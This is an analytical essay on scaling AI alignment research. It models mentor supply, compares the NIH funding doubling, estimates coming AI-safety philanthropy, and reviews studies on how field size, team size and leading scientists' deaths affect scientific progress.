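| Each mentor trains four fellows (s = 4) | 19% | 4 |
| s = 4, but only 5% become mentors | 10% | 7 |
| s = 4, but only 4% become mentors | 8% | 9 |

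Doubling the number of fellows per mentor has the largest effect, but only if the fellows are as likely as before to become mentors. If the extra load halves that likelihood, the gain disappears, and if it cuts it by more than half, the pool grows more slowly than it did with two fellows per mentor. If the likelihood fell in the same proportion as trainees' survival did between small and big physics groups in 1990, growth would be about 11 per cent instead of 19. The model also assumes that later mentors are as good as earlier ones, so it understates the damage if badly supervised fellows become bad supervisors.

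Even a successful doubling would add no mentors for the first three years, because nobody trained under the new arrangement would be ready to mentor before then. If alignment has a deadline, that delay may matter more than the growth rate.

If the number of mentors grew by 10 per cent a year while the field's headcount kept growing at McAleese's figure of 21 per cent, the number of researchers per mentor would double in about seven years.

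But MATS's pool of mentors more than quadrupled between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, and alumni can account for only part of that growth. MATS had 446 alumni before its summer 2026 programme, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. If a tenth of them became mentors, that would be about 45 people, many of whom finished too recently to have much experience. The other new mentors must already have been researchers, a group the model doesn't include. A programme can grow very quickly by recruiting existing researchers, but once most of the willing ones have joined, growth depends on training again.

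### Ways to get more supervision

Senior recruits from other fields would add to the pool without the delay. In the model, adding ten of them to a pool of 100 would double its growth that year. How soon they can supervise depends on what they have to do. MATS Research found in 2024 that organisations often succeeded in hiring amplifiers with little AI safety experience. Iterators from outside could need six months or more to learn the field, and connectors were almost impossible to recruit, because they learn to reason about AI safety mostly by doing it. An experienced manager from elsewhere could therefore take over weekly supervision fairly soon, but someone else would have to choose the problems.

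PIBBSS, a summer fellowship that brings academics from other fields into AI safety, reported that its 2024 fellows were more senior than before and produced more complete research. One mentor rated a piece of their work at about the 70th percentile of papers in its area, which is respectable for a newcomer. These results are somewhat encouraging, but PIBBSS was judging its own programme, and good research by a senior fellow doesn't show that the fellow is ready to mentor others.

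People could also start mentoring earlier. SPAR lets MATS fellows and junior graduate students lead projects close to their own research, while professors and senior graduate students can propose any AI safety project. This shortens the wait for new mentors, but MATS alumni found inexperienced mentors less useful, so fewer of the people such mentors train may become mentors themselves.

Group supervision saves time when several fellows need the same advice. In winter 2023–24, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda taught 30 people online for about a month. They finished with research projects in pairs, and Nanda used the results to choose ten people for the main programme. Real research is probably a better test of applicants than an application form. Fellows also learn from one another. In the alumni analysis, 82 per cent called their peers a significant or the most valuable part of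 MATS, while 72 per cent said the same of mentorship. However, group meetings may be a poor fit once fellows have separate projects. One mentor switched to individual meetings after fellows complained to their research manager.

A longer programme gives fellows more time to become independent, but it also occupies their mentors for longer. If a mentor can supervise two fellows at once, doubling the length of the programme halves the number trained each year. In the model, the longer programme would have to double the share of fellows who become mentors to keep growth the same. Fellows may need less supervision in later months, which would make the required increase smaller. About three-quarters of MATS fellows already stay on for a further six to 12 months, according to *Applying to MATS*.

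Employers in the 23 interviews wanted longer programmes because, they said, three months was often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Yet some also proposed four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates. MATS (2026) has partly combined the two by moving to three ten-week programmes a year while keeping its long extensions. Short trials for many people, followed by long placements for those who do well, would reserve most of the mentors' time for fellows who have already shown that they can use it.

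## What does a sudden rise in funding do to a field?

More fellows, longer placements and extra research managers cost money, and alignment research may soon have much more of it. A funding shock is a large, sudden change in a field's funding that doesn't arise from the field's own progress. One of the best-known examples in science began in 1998, when the United States started doubling the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The budget doubled over five years and then almost stopped growing.

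### Fewer grants from a bigger budget

The NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. This was a 66 per cent increase after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research, according to *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009). The budget then grew by 3 per cent in 2004, 2.2 per cent in 2005 and not at all in the next two years. Costs kept rising, so by 2007 the budget had lost 10.9 per cent of its purchasing power.

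By Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, the NIH's budget rose by 66 per cent and then fell by 10.9 per cent, which left it 48 per cent larger than before the rise. Their shorter article for Issues in Science and Technology, *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008), says the fall largely undid the increase, but these figures don't support that. After the freeze, the NIH had far more money than in 1998 but made fewer of the standard grants that pay for a scientist's own laboratory.

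| Standard NIH grants | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people without an earlier grant | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Grants to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from people with an earlier grant | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Grants to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

Part of the explanation is that the grants had become larger. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of grants for new projects rose by 30 per cent, while their average value rose by 59 per cent, from about $217,000 to $345,000. When the growth stopped, the NIH protected the size of its grants and cut the number of new ones by a fifth.

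Scientists applied more often because their chances had worsened. By 2007, the NIH was receiving about two proposals for new projects from each scientist who eventually won a grant, and only 8 per cent of first attempts succeeded, compared with 17 per cent in 2003. They spent more time writing proposals and had less time to review other people's. Applications also increased because more people were seeking their first grant. Their number rose from 6,161 in 1998 to 7,380 in 2003, and kept rising after the boom, to 8,180 in 2006. Most were newly hired assistant professors, and universities had presumably hired some of them because they expected the money to last.

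### What happened to young researchers

The doubling helped young scientists less than one might expect. During those years, the number of postdocs in the biological sciences (researchers with doctorates on temporary contracts in someone else's laboratory) grew by 18 per cent, while the number of senior academics in the life sciences grew by 13 per cent. When funding stopped growing, both groups almost stopped growing too, so people who had joined during the boom were competing for a nearly fixed number of permanent posts. About three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s, but by the 2000s no more than 20 to 30 per cent could expect an academic research job.

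Most of that decline came before the doubling. The life sciences had one postdoc for every two tenured academics in 1987 and three for every four in 1999. The average age at which scientists won their first standard grant had also been rising for decades, from 35 in 1970 to 37 in the mid-1980s and almost 43 in 2005. Scientists aged 35 or under received 22 per cent of these grants in 1980 and 3 per cent in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen criticize the NIH for not using its billions of new dollars to reverse the trend, but they don't blame the doubling for causing it.

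The damage from the freeze is easier to connect with the boom. The NIH's own laboratories lost 9 per cent of their lead scientists. Many young researchers in universities and medical centres had taken jobs on "soft money", meaning their salaries depended on winning the next grant. In *Doubling Down*, Sampat (2024) judges that the effects of the doubling were mixed at best, and adds that annual budgets pressured the NIH to spend the money quickly.

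### Why a flat budget caused a crisis

A funder that makes multi-year grants has already promised most of each year's budget. Suppose each grant costs one unit a year for four years, and the funder's budget doubles over five years and then stays level.

| Year | Budget | Owed on earlier grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 115 | 75 | 40 |
| 2 | 132 | 90 | 42 |
| 3 | 152 | 107 | 45 |
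| 4 | 174 | 127 | 47 |
| 5 | 200 | 134 | 66 |
| 6 | 200 | 158 | 42 |

A budget of 200 can support 50 new grants a year in the long run, so the 66 made in year 5 can't be sustained. In year 6 the number falls by more than a third without any cut to the budget. If the budget had fallen by 5 per cent that year, it would have covered only 32 new grants, less than half as many as the year before. The NIH limited the drop in new grants by trimming those it had already made, but the same arithmetic applied.

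Something similar happens to people. Freeman and Van Reenen borrow a model that economists use for investment in machines:

K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t − 1) + I(t)

To grow to 2,000 researchers in five years, a field of 1,000 that loses 5 per cent of its researchers each year has to recruit 250 people in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that, it needs only 100 a year to replace those who leave. The laboratories and programmes that trained 290 people a year then need to train only about a third as many, and the last recruits finish their training just as the openings disappear. If the field takes 20 years instead, recruitment peaks at about 148 a year before it falls to 100.

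Rapid growth is also more expensive, because building five laboratories at once probably disrupts a university more than building them one after another. If the cost of disruption rises with the square of each year's growth, a common assumption in such models, the total cost of disruption is four times as high for the five-year expansion as for the 20-year one. Freeman and Van Reenen conclude that budgets should grow slowly and steadily. However, their model leaves out the value of having the extra researchers 15 years sooner, which would be most of the benefit to people who think alignment has a deadline.

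### Higher pay and reluctant scientists

More funding can also raise the price of research instead of the amount. Most research spending goes on salaries, and scientists take years to train, so a sudden increase partly bids up the pay of existing scientists. The economist Austan Goolsbee tested this with American wage data in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). He found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30 to 50 per cent too high. The higher pay also made research more expensive for companies that received no government money, which would lead some of them to do less of it.

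For example, if a funder's budget rises by 50 per cent and pay rises by 20 per cent, the funder can employ only 25 per cent more people. In the long run, better pay should attract more people into science. Immigration can speed this up. Much of the growth in the number of postdocs in the United States during the doubling came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also earned their doctorates abroad.

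A funder may also want existing scientists to work on something new. Kyle Myers measured how much this costs in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) by looking at which scientists applied when the NIH offered money for research on a specified topic. Getting a scientist to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount of money. We would expect this if scientists know about the pivot penalty, since they lose some of the value of what they have learned. But Myers also found that these targeted grants tended to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

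Alignment funders may be able to pay less to get researchers to change topics. Many machine-learning researchers already write safety papers without any visible tie to safety funders, so they evidently don't need a safety grant to take up the subject. It could still be expensive to move them from safety topics that are popular in machine learning to ones a funder considers neglected.

### Evidence that the money worked

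It is hard to say whether the doubling improved American science. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at about its earlier pace, and biology and medicine didn't increase their share of the country's scientific articles despite receiving a larger share of the money. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one. Winning only slightly increased how much they published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists.

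This evidence is inconclusive, because papers are a crude measure of progress and nobody knows how many there would have been without the doubling. Someone who narrowly misses a grant can apply again or find another funder, so comparing winners with losers understates the effect of giving all of them less money. It was also too early to judge in 2008, because a discovery can take decades to become a drug.

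Studies that trace the effects of funding further find larger benefits. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses a quirk in how the NIH allocates money. Review committees rank proposals that use similar science together, whatever the disease, but institutes responsible for different diseases fund them from separate budgets. Two research areas with equally good proposals can therefore receive different amounts, depending on how the rankings happen to fall. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 additional patents by private companies. Because these funding differences were accidental, the result is unlikely to reflect a tendency to fund areas that were about to succeed anyway.

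*What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025), by Azoulay, Clancy and colleagues, examines a hypothetical cut in funding rather than a rise. The economists identified past grants that had ranked low enough to lose their funding under a budget 40 per cent smaller, then checked whether the patents behind new drugs cited papers from those grants. More than half of the drugs that American regulators had approved since 2000 had a patent citing at least one such paper. A citation doesn't prove that the drug depended on the paper, and another scientist might have made the same discovery a little later. But the result is strong evidence against the view that the last grants a funder makes are a waste. It also fits MATS's difficulty in ranking its stronger applicants.

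These results and Freeman and Van Reenen's criticism can both be right. The patent and drug studies show that a large research budget is worth having, but they provide little evidence about how quickly to reach it. A research area that gets a small windfall can hire postdocs who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but when every area's funding doubles at once, the areas all compete for the same people. Sampat, who worked on both of the favourable studies, accepts the case for a larger NIH budget but wants gradual growth and more experiments on how to spend it.

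### How much money might alignment get?

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Berger (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS that over $200 million of its giving that year came from other donors. In spring 2026, Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected Good Ventures to provide around $1 billion that year for AI alone.

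Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that all AI safety grantmakers together directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and would direct more than a billion in 2026. AI safety funders may therefore have doubled their spending in one year, while the NIH took five years to double its spending.

The billion pays for work on policy, information security and communications as well as technical research, and Muehlhauser gives no separate figure for each. Even a minority share for technical research would be large for such a small field. A quarter of the money would support about 830 technical researchers at $300,000 each, including overheads. That is more than the 604 in McAleese's entire 2025 headcount, many of whom work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

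In a September interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger gave a much larger figure of roughly $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy from AI wealth. That figure covers every cause from malaria to animal welfare. He was rounding an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who calculated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. The estimate depends on both companies listing and on donors spending much faster than foundations usually do.

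Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money. The company has put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half of its employees have joined a donation programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, giving three for each one pledged by longer-serving staff. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. The table values each source at $87.64 a share, the closing price on 23 November.

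| Source | Approximate value | Purpose | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Undecided | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | Causes that employees choose | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Undecided | Up to a year after the listing, with part of it around May 2027 |

None of this is money for alignment research yet. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its AI safety and interpretability work will continue inside the company, while the fund is for other kinds of giving, such as helping with AI's effects on jobs. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and Anthropic describes them as revocable in its filing. The employees' money looks the most promising for alignment, since many of them know the subject and some have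 close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has supported AI safety for years. They could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026), but most will have to wait until the following spring to sell or give away the bulk. Donors can also leave money in charitable accounts with no deadline for passing it on.

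Still, if 1 per cent of the $70 billion from employees and the company's match went to technical alignment research each year, that would be $700 million. Even that small a share could transform the field, so its funders don't need to believe the largest forecasts to start preparing.

### Are grantmakers and founders the new limit?

Muehlhauser, who works at Coefficient Giving, argues that the field already has more money than it can spend well. Dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people can find good projects, check them and recruit founders for projects that don't exist yet. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. Muehlhauser says that if the organisation hires one person fewer, that money usually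 goes unspent for another year.

Hazell, who worked at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, regularly saw it reject or delay proposals that seemed good enough, because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient Giving also closed a call for proposals so that staff could spend more time creating new organisations. That work involves identifying a gap, finding someone who can fill it and helping them start, which takes much more staff time per dollar than judging applications. Muehlhauser accepts that founders are scarce too, but thinks grantmakers with more time could find more of them, including people from outside the usual circles.

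Hazell estimated, in 20 minutes and with little confidence, that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. If they direct $1 billion a year, each handles $17 million to $33 million on average. A reader of Muehlhauser's post instead compared the number of grantmakers with the number of people in the field. The reader extrapolated from McAleese's headcounts to get about 1,400 people, or 28 per grantmaker, and said that workload didn't seem impossible. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio left out people who could work in the field if someone funded them.

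Another reader, called Scott, named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Scott also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary grantmakers who spend a month or two reviewing applications and then direct millions of dollars to such groups. Either this method works and Coefficient Giving could copy it, or the fund is doing harm.

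Muehlhauser answered that an organisation Coefficient Giving admires can still be short of money for several reasons. It may want to depend less on one funder. It may be able to use more money, but not well enough to beat the alternatives. Coefficient Giving may have funded it recently and have no time to reassess it, or may have put it in a queue. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications, whereas most of the new staff time at Coefficient Giving would go into strategy and creating organisations.

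The reply is reasonable, but some of it supports Scott's case. A quick and slightly careless grant now might be better than a careful one next year if an organisation with a good record is waiting in a queue. A few part-time assessors could make such grants without any of the skills needed to recruit founders. Scott's list has weaknesses too. METR was short of people rather than money, so another $10 million might change little there, though MATS has had mentors who wanted more fellows than it could afford. The five grants would total $50 million, a twentieth of what Good Ventures expected to spend in the year, so Coefficient Giving would still need other projects for most of its money.

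The recruitment raises doubts about how scarce grantmakers are. Coefficient Giving extended its deadline because it had too few applications, and later told unsuccessful applicants that it had received more than 1,500. Muehlhauser says it often hires fewer people than it planned, because it won't go below a certain standard and its managers have little time to supervise. But some of its successful grantmakers had come straight from university. Readers asked why it didn't accept slightly weaker candidates, or hire more managers, if the alternative was to leave millions unspent. The shortage looks much like the one in research, with many applicants, uncertain selection and too few experienced people to train them.

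Both posts were also written to attract applicants, and their authors had made careers in the work they describe. Hazell's observation that good proposals go unfunded is the strongest evidence, because this is what we would expect if the limit were the capacity to judge projects. The case for spending more time on new organisations is weaker. One reader noted that if the field has plenty of money and few strong applicants, extra grantmakers help only if they can create good projects, and asked for evidence that they can. Muehlhauser reports strong success but gives few details. Hazell mentions that MATS began as a student side project with a grant of $250,000 in 2019. That is impressive, but it is one example chosen with hindsight.

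### What the NIH case predicts for alignment

If alignment funding grows as fast as its funders expect, some of it will probably go to higher salaries. Few experienced researchers are free to change jobs, and funders would be bidding against AI companies for them. Higher salaries might draw some researchers out of industry, which would benefit the independent part of the field. But if one safety organisation just hires from another, donors pay more for the same research.

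The number of newcomers is likely to grow before the number of permanent jobs does. A fellowship can add places within months, just as a laboratory can take on another postdoc, but a new research team needs a leader. The programmes were already on course to train far more fellows in 2026 than the field could employ full-time. Extra money for fellowships alone would widen that gap, and the NIH's experience suggests that young researchers would suffer for it when growth slowed.

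Alignment researchers would find other jobs more easily than biologists did, because people who can train and test large models should be hired quickly. A downturn would probably cause less unemployment, but the loss to the field would be much the same, and some of the people who left would end up making AI more capable.

Foundations can also save money in good years and spend it in bad ones, which the NIH couldn't do because Congress sets its budget each year. Freeman and Van Reenen proposed a similar reserve for universities, to support researchers when budgets level off. The money that Muehlhauser describes as sitting in an account could likewise keep organisations going later. But the research it could fund in the meantime doesn't happen, which is a serious loss for anybody who expects the decisive years to come soon.

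A reserve held in AI shares would offer little protection. According to Sataua's *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026), the founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic stock was worth nearly $80 billion in late October. At the listing price a month later, the same promise was worth $112 billion. The shares then fell 21 per cent, from $111.50 at the first trade on 19 November to $87.64 at the close on 23 November. In the worked example, a fall of that size in the funder's income in year 6 would leave nothing for new grants. Real donors don't adjust their giving to each day's share price, but a long slump would have the same effect. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the billions of shares still waiting for release could push the price down over the next year, when donors hope to sell.

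The effective altruism movement lost one of its main backers, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports the head of a charity in the movement saying that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any single funder. A field that depends on thousands of Anthropic employees would have many donors, but their donations would depend on the price of the same stock. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies also increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. A crash could also lead the companies to cut their own safety teams, so grants and company jobs might disappear together.

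How much harm this would do depends on the reason for the crash. If investors lost faith because AI progress had stalled, alignment researchers might have more time. If the cause was high interest rates or a price war between AI companies, the research would be just as urgent but have less funding. Experienced people would then leave the companies and ask for lower salaries, so a funder that had sold its shares early could hire researchers who would turn down almost any salary it offered today.

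## Do larger fields find better directions or crowd around old ones?

Funding can greatly expand alignment research, but growth could raise or lower D, the share of work that goes into directions that matter. More researchers explore more directions, but they also produce more work than anyone can read and may copy one another.

### The same famous papers

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that the ranking of the most-cited papers changed less from year to year in larger fields. They studied 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations between 1960 and 2014, using Web of Science's 241 subjects as fields and the number of papers published in a year as a field's size. For each subject, they ranked the 50 most-cited papers in one year and correlated that ranking with the next year's. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0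 means it did not help predict the next year's order. The correlation was typically 0.25 in subjects with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in subjects with 100,000.

Citations also became more concentrated. The table follows one subject, electrical and electronic engineering, as it grew.

| Papers a year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
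| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

In the largest subjects, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 per cent received about 17 per cent fewer. New papers rarely joined the most-cited group, and the few that joined did so almost immediately. Among papers from 1980 that ever reached the top 0.1 per cent, the median paper took nine years to get there in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a subject with 100,000.

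Chu and Evans propose two reasons. The first is that nobody can read 100,000 papers, so readers and reviewers judge a new one by the famous papers it resembles. Authors learn to present their work as an extension of those papers, and an idea that doesn't resemble any of them is hard to publish. The second is that so many new ideas arrive at once in a large field that they compete for attention before any of them can become widely known. In a small field, a few people notice a paper and cite it, their readers find it through those citations, and after some years everybody knows it.

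Experienced researchers behave in the same way. The same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to papers in the top 1 per cent when the field was ten times larger. The field's size when the author entered it mattered far less, so hiring researchers who started when the field was smaller wouldn't prevent citations from concentrating on the top papers.

Large fields also tend to be old, and age could explain some of the pattern. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself over time and controlled for the calendar year. They found that a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, growth from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would add 0.18, rather than the 0.49 from the simple comparison.

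Chance probably explains some of the rest. If a paper gets about ten citations a year, its count will vary by three or so through luck alone, enough to move it many places in a ranking, while the count for a paper with 1,000 will vary by only about 3 per cent. The list of top papers would therefore look more stable in a large field even if opinions about them were equally settled in small fields. But luck can't easily explain why the top papers' share of citations grows, so some of the hardening is probably real.

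### Problems that nobody chooses

It is less clear that the hardening slows discovery. A 1976 paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982. It describes a way to measure protein, and biologists cite it because they use the method. Chu and Evans admit that molecular biology is hardly stagnant. Citations also can't show whether everyone in a field has found the right approach or made the same mistake.

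Evidence about which problems scientists choose is more direct. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that biologists neglect highly promising human genes that they could study with current techniques. The list of popular genes was largely set by about 2000. Possible causes include the supply of ready-made laboratory materials, funders' preferences and junior researchers' career prospects. Someone who picks a neglected gene starts with few tools and little earlier work, so choosing a popular gene can be safer for each researcher even when it is worse for the field.

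### Is science becoming less disruptive?

Chu and Evans also found that papers in larger fields were less likely to displace earlier work. They used the disruption index, which compares three groups of later papers:

disruption index = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and c the number that cite only the references. The index approaches 1 if people cite the paper and stop citing its references, and −1 if they always cite them together. In subjects with 1,000 papers a year, 49 per cent of papers scored above zero, compared with 27 per cent at 10,000 papers a year and 13 per cent at 100,000.

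The same index is central to a long dispute about science as a whole. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and reported in Nature in 2023 that average disruptiveness had fallen steeply since the mid-twentieth century. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* notes that their result reached congressional hearings and White House speeches.

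Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 once anyone cites it. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from the original charts, although they still counted towards the averages. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 such papers with no recorded references in another database, SciSciNet, and found that 93 did have references. Older records are less complete, so the average score would fall as record-keeping improved. When these papers were excluded, the decline almost disappeared for papers, and it shrank considerably for patents after the same correction.

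Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the errors were mostly in their critics' data. Web of Science, their own main source, held 48 of the 100 papers and had correct references for 45 of them. A fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research; it included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* books. Even after they removed from SciSciNet every work without references, average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical model to their own data, disruptiveness fell by 0.082, nearly the difference between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

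Nature published the critique and a reply on the same day in August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title. According to their university, VUB (2026), they write in the published version that data artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, and they don't conclude that science is becoming more groundbreaking. Missing references probably account for only part of the decline in the original curve.

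Even a real fall in the index may not mean fewer breakthroughs. Suppose a paper has a = 60, b = 20 and c = 20, which gives a score of 0.4. If it had also cited one famous article that 100 other papers cite, c would be 120 and the score would be 0.2, although the paper would be no less original. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) reports that the average article in Nature had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. After adjusting for this and other changes in citation habits, it finds that disruptiveness rose very slightly between 2005 and 2015.

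Park and colleagues can point to several studies that find a decline with measures that don't use citations, such as the wording of papers, which answers this objection better than more citation counts would. They also mention studies in which disruptiveness is rising in young or fast-moving fields, including AI. But even when average disruptiveness falls, the number of breakthroughs can stay the same or grow, if the number of ordinary papers grows faster. The number of breakthroughs matters more than the average to someone deciding whether to enlarge a field.

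### Small teams and large teams

If large fields crowd around old ideas, it might help to divide them into small teams. In 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans applied the disruption index to 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. According to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), they found that teams of up to three people more often introduced new ideas and drew on older, less popular work, whereas large teams developed recent and prominent ideas. Large teams often took up the small teams' discoveries, so Wu, Wang and Evans argued for supporting both.

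Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the result arises because large teams cite more papers and the index falls as reference lists lengthen. When they deleted references at random until papers by large and small teams had lists of similar length, the large teams scored higher. They also designed an index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores. This index separated Nobel-winning papers from ordinary ones better than the old one did, and large teams again scored higher on it in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers.

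Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Their example is a Nobel-winning paper from 1995 that reported an exotic state of matter in sodium atoms, soon after another group had produced it in rubidium. The old index scores the paper −0.55, which classes it as developing the earlier discovery, while the new index scores it +0.61, which classes it as disruptive. Most papers cite a few famous works and many obscure ones, and the obscure ones raise the new index's average almost regardless of what the paper did. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old index classed as developing earlier work, the new index classed 106 as disruptive.

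That is a serious problem for the new index, but the reply doesn't establish the case for small teams. Lin and colleagues show that, among papers with equally long reference lists, teams are more likely than single authors to do strongly developmental work, but not that small teams are more likely to do strongly disruptive work. The deletion test also has a weakness, because deleting references raises a paper's score and large teams' papers lost the most references. Petersen and colleagues found that team size had very little effect on the index in either direction, so this evidence gives a funder no good reason to prefer one size.

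### When a leading scientist dies

Scientists' deaths provide better evidence than comparisons between fields, because a death seldom has anything to do with how promising the field is. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. A program that matches papers by keywords and wording, not citations, identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked. The study compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. Both groups of subfields had followed the same trend before the deaths.

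After the scientists died, their collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, and everybody else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 per cent, which was within the margin of error. Non-collaborators' output increased most among the best papers.

| Long-run citations of non-collaborators' papers | Change after the death |
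|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (uncertain) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The people who moved in came from other fields and weren't rivals already working in the subfield. They worked on its central topics but built on literature from outside it. Few of the dead scientists had held positions from which they could have blocked others' grants or papers. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had simply been reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. The effect was strongest where the scientist had been especially accomplished. Fewer outsiders came where the scientist's close collaborators still controlled funding or journals.

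An earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), seems to point the other way. It followed the co-authors of 112 eminent scientists who died suddenly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover. The fall was largest for those who had worked on the most similar ideas, but no larger than average for those whose colleague had been well connected to funders, so the co-authors had apparently lost a source of ideas.

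Both results can hold because the studies measure different things. *Superstar Extinction* tracks people wherever they publish, while the later study tracks a topic whoever writes about it. A leading scientist can make 50 colleagues more productive while discouraging outsiders who would have approached the problem differently. When that scientist dies, the colleagues' loss is visible immediately, but nobody knows about the outsiders until they enter the field. As with the émigré chemists, part of the subfield's gain was probably a loss to the fields the newcomers came from.

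### How much does doubling a field add?

Economists often summarise crowding in a single number:

output = A × R^λ

R is the number of researchers, A stands for everything else that affects their output, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly output rises with the number of researchers. Doubling the researchers doubles output if λ is 1, but if λ is 0.5, output rises by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 41 per cent, and each researcher produces about 29 per cent less on average. One more researcher adds λ times the average researcher's output, or half the average when λ is 0.5.

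| λ | Output after doubling the field | Output after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +100% | 10 times |
| 0.75 | +68% | 5.6 times |
| 0.5 | +41% | 3.2 times |
| 0.25 | +19% | 1.8 times |

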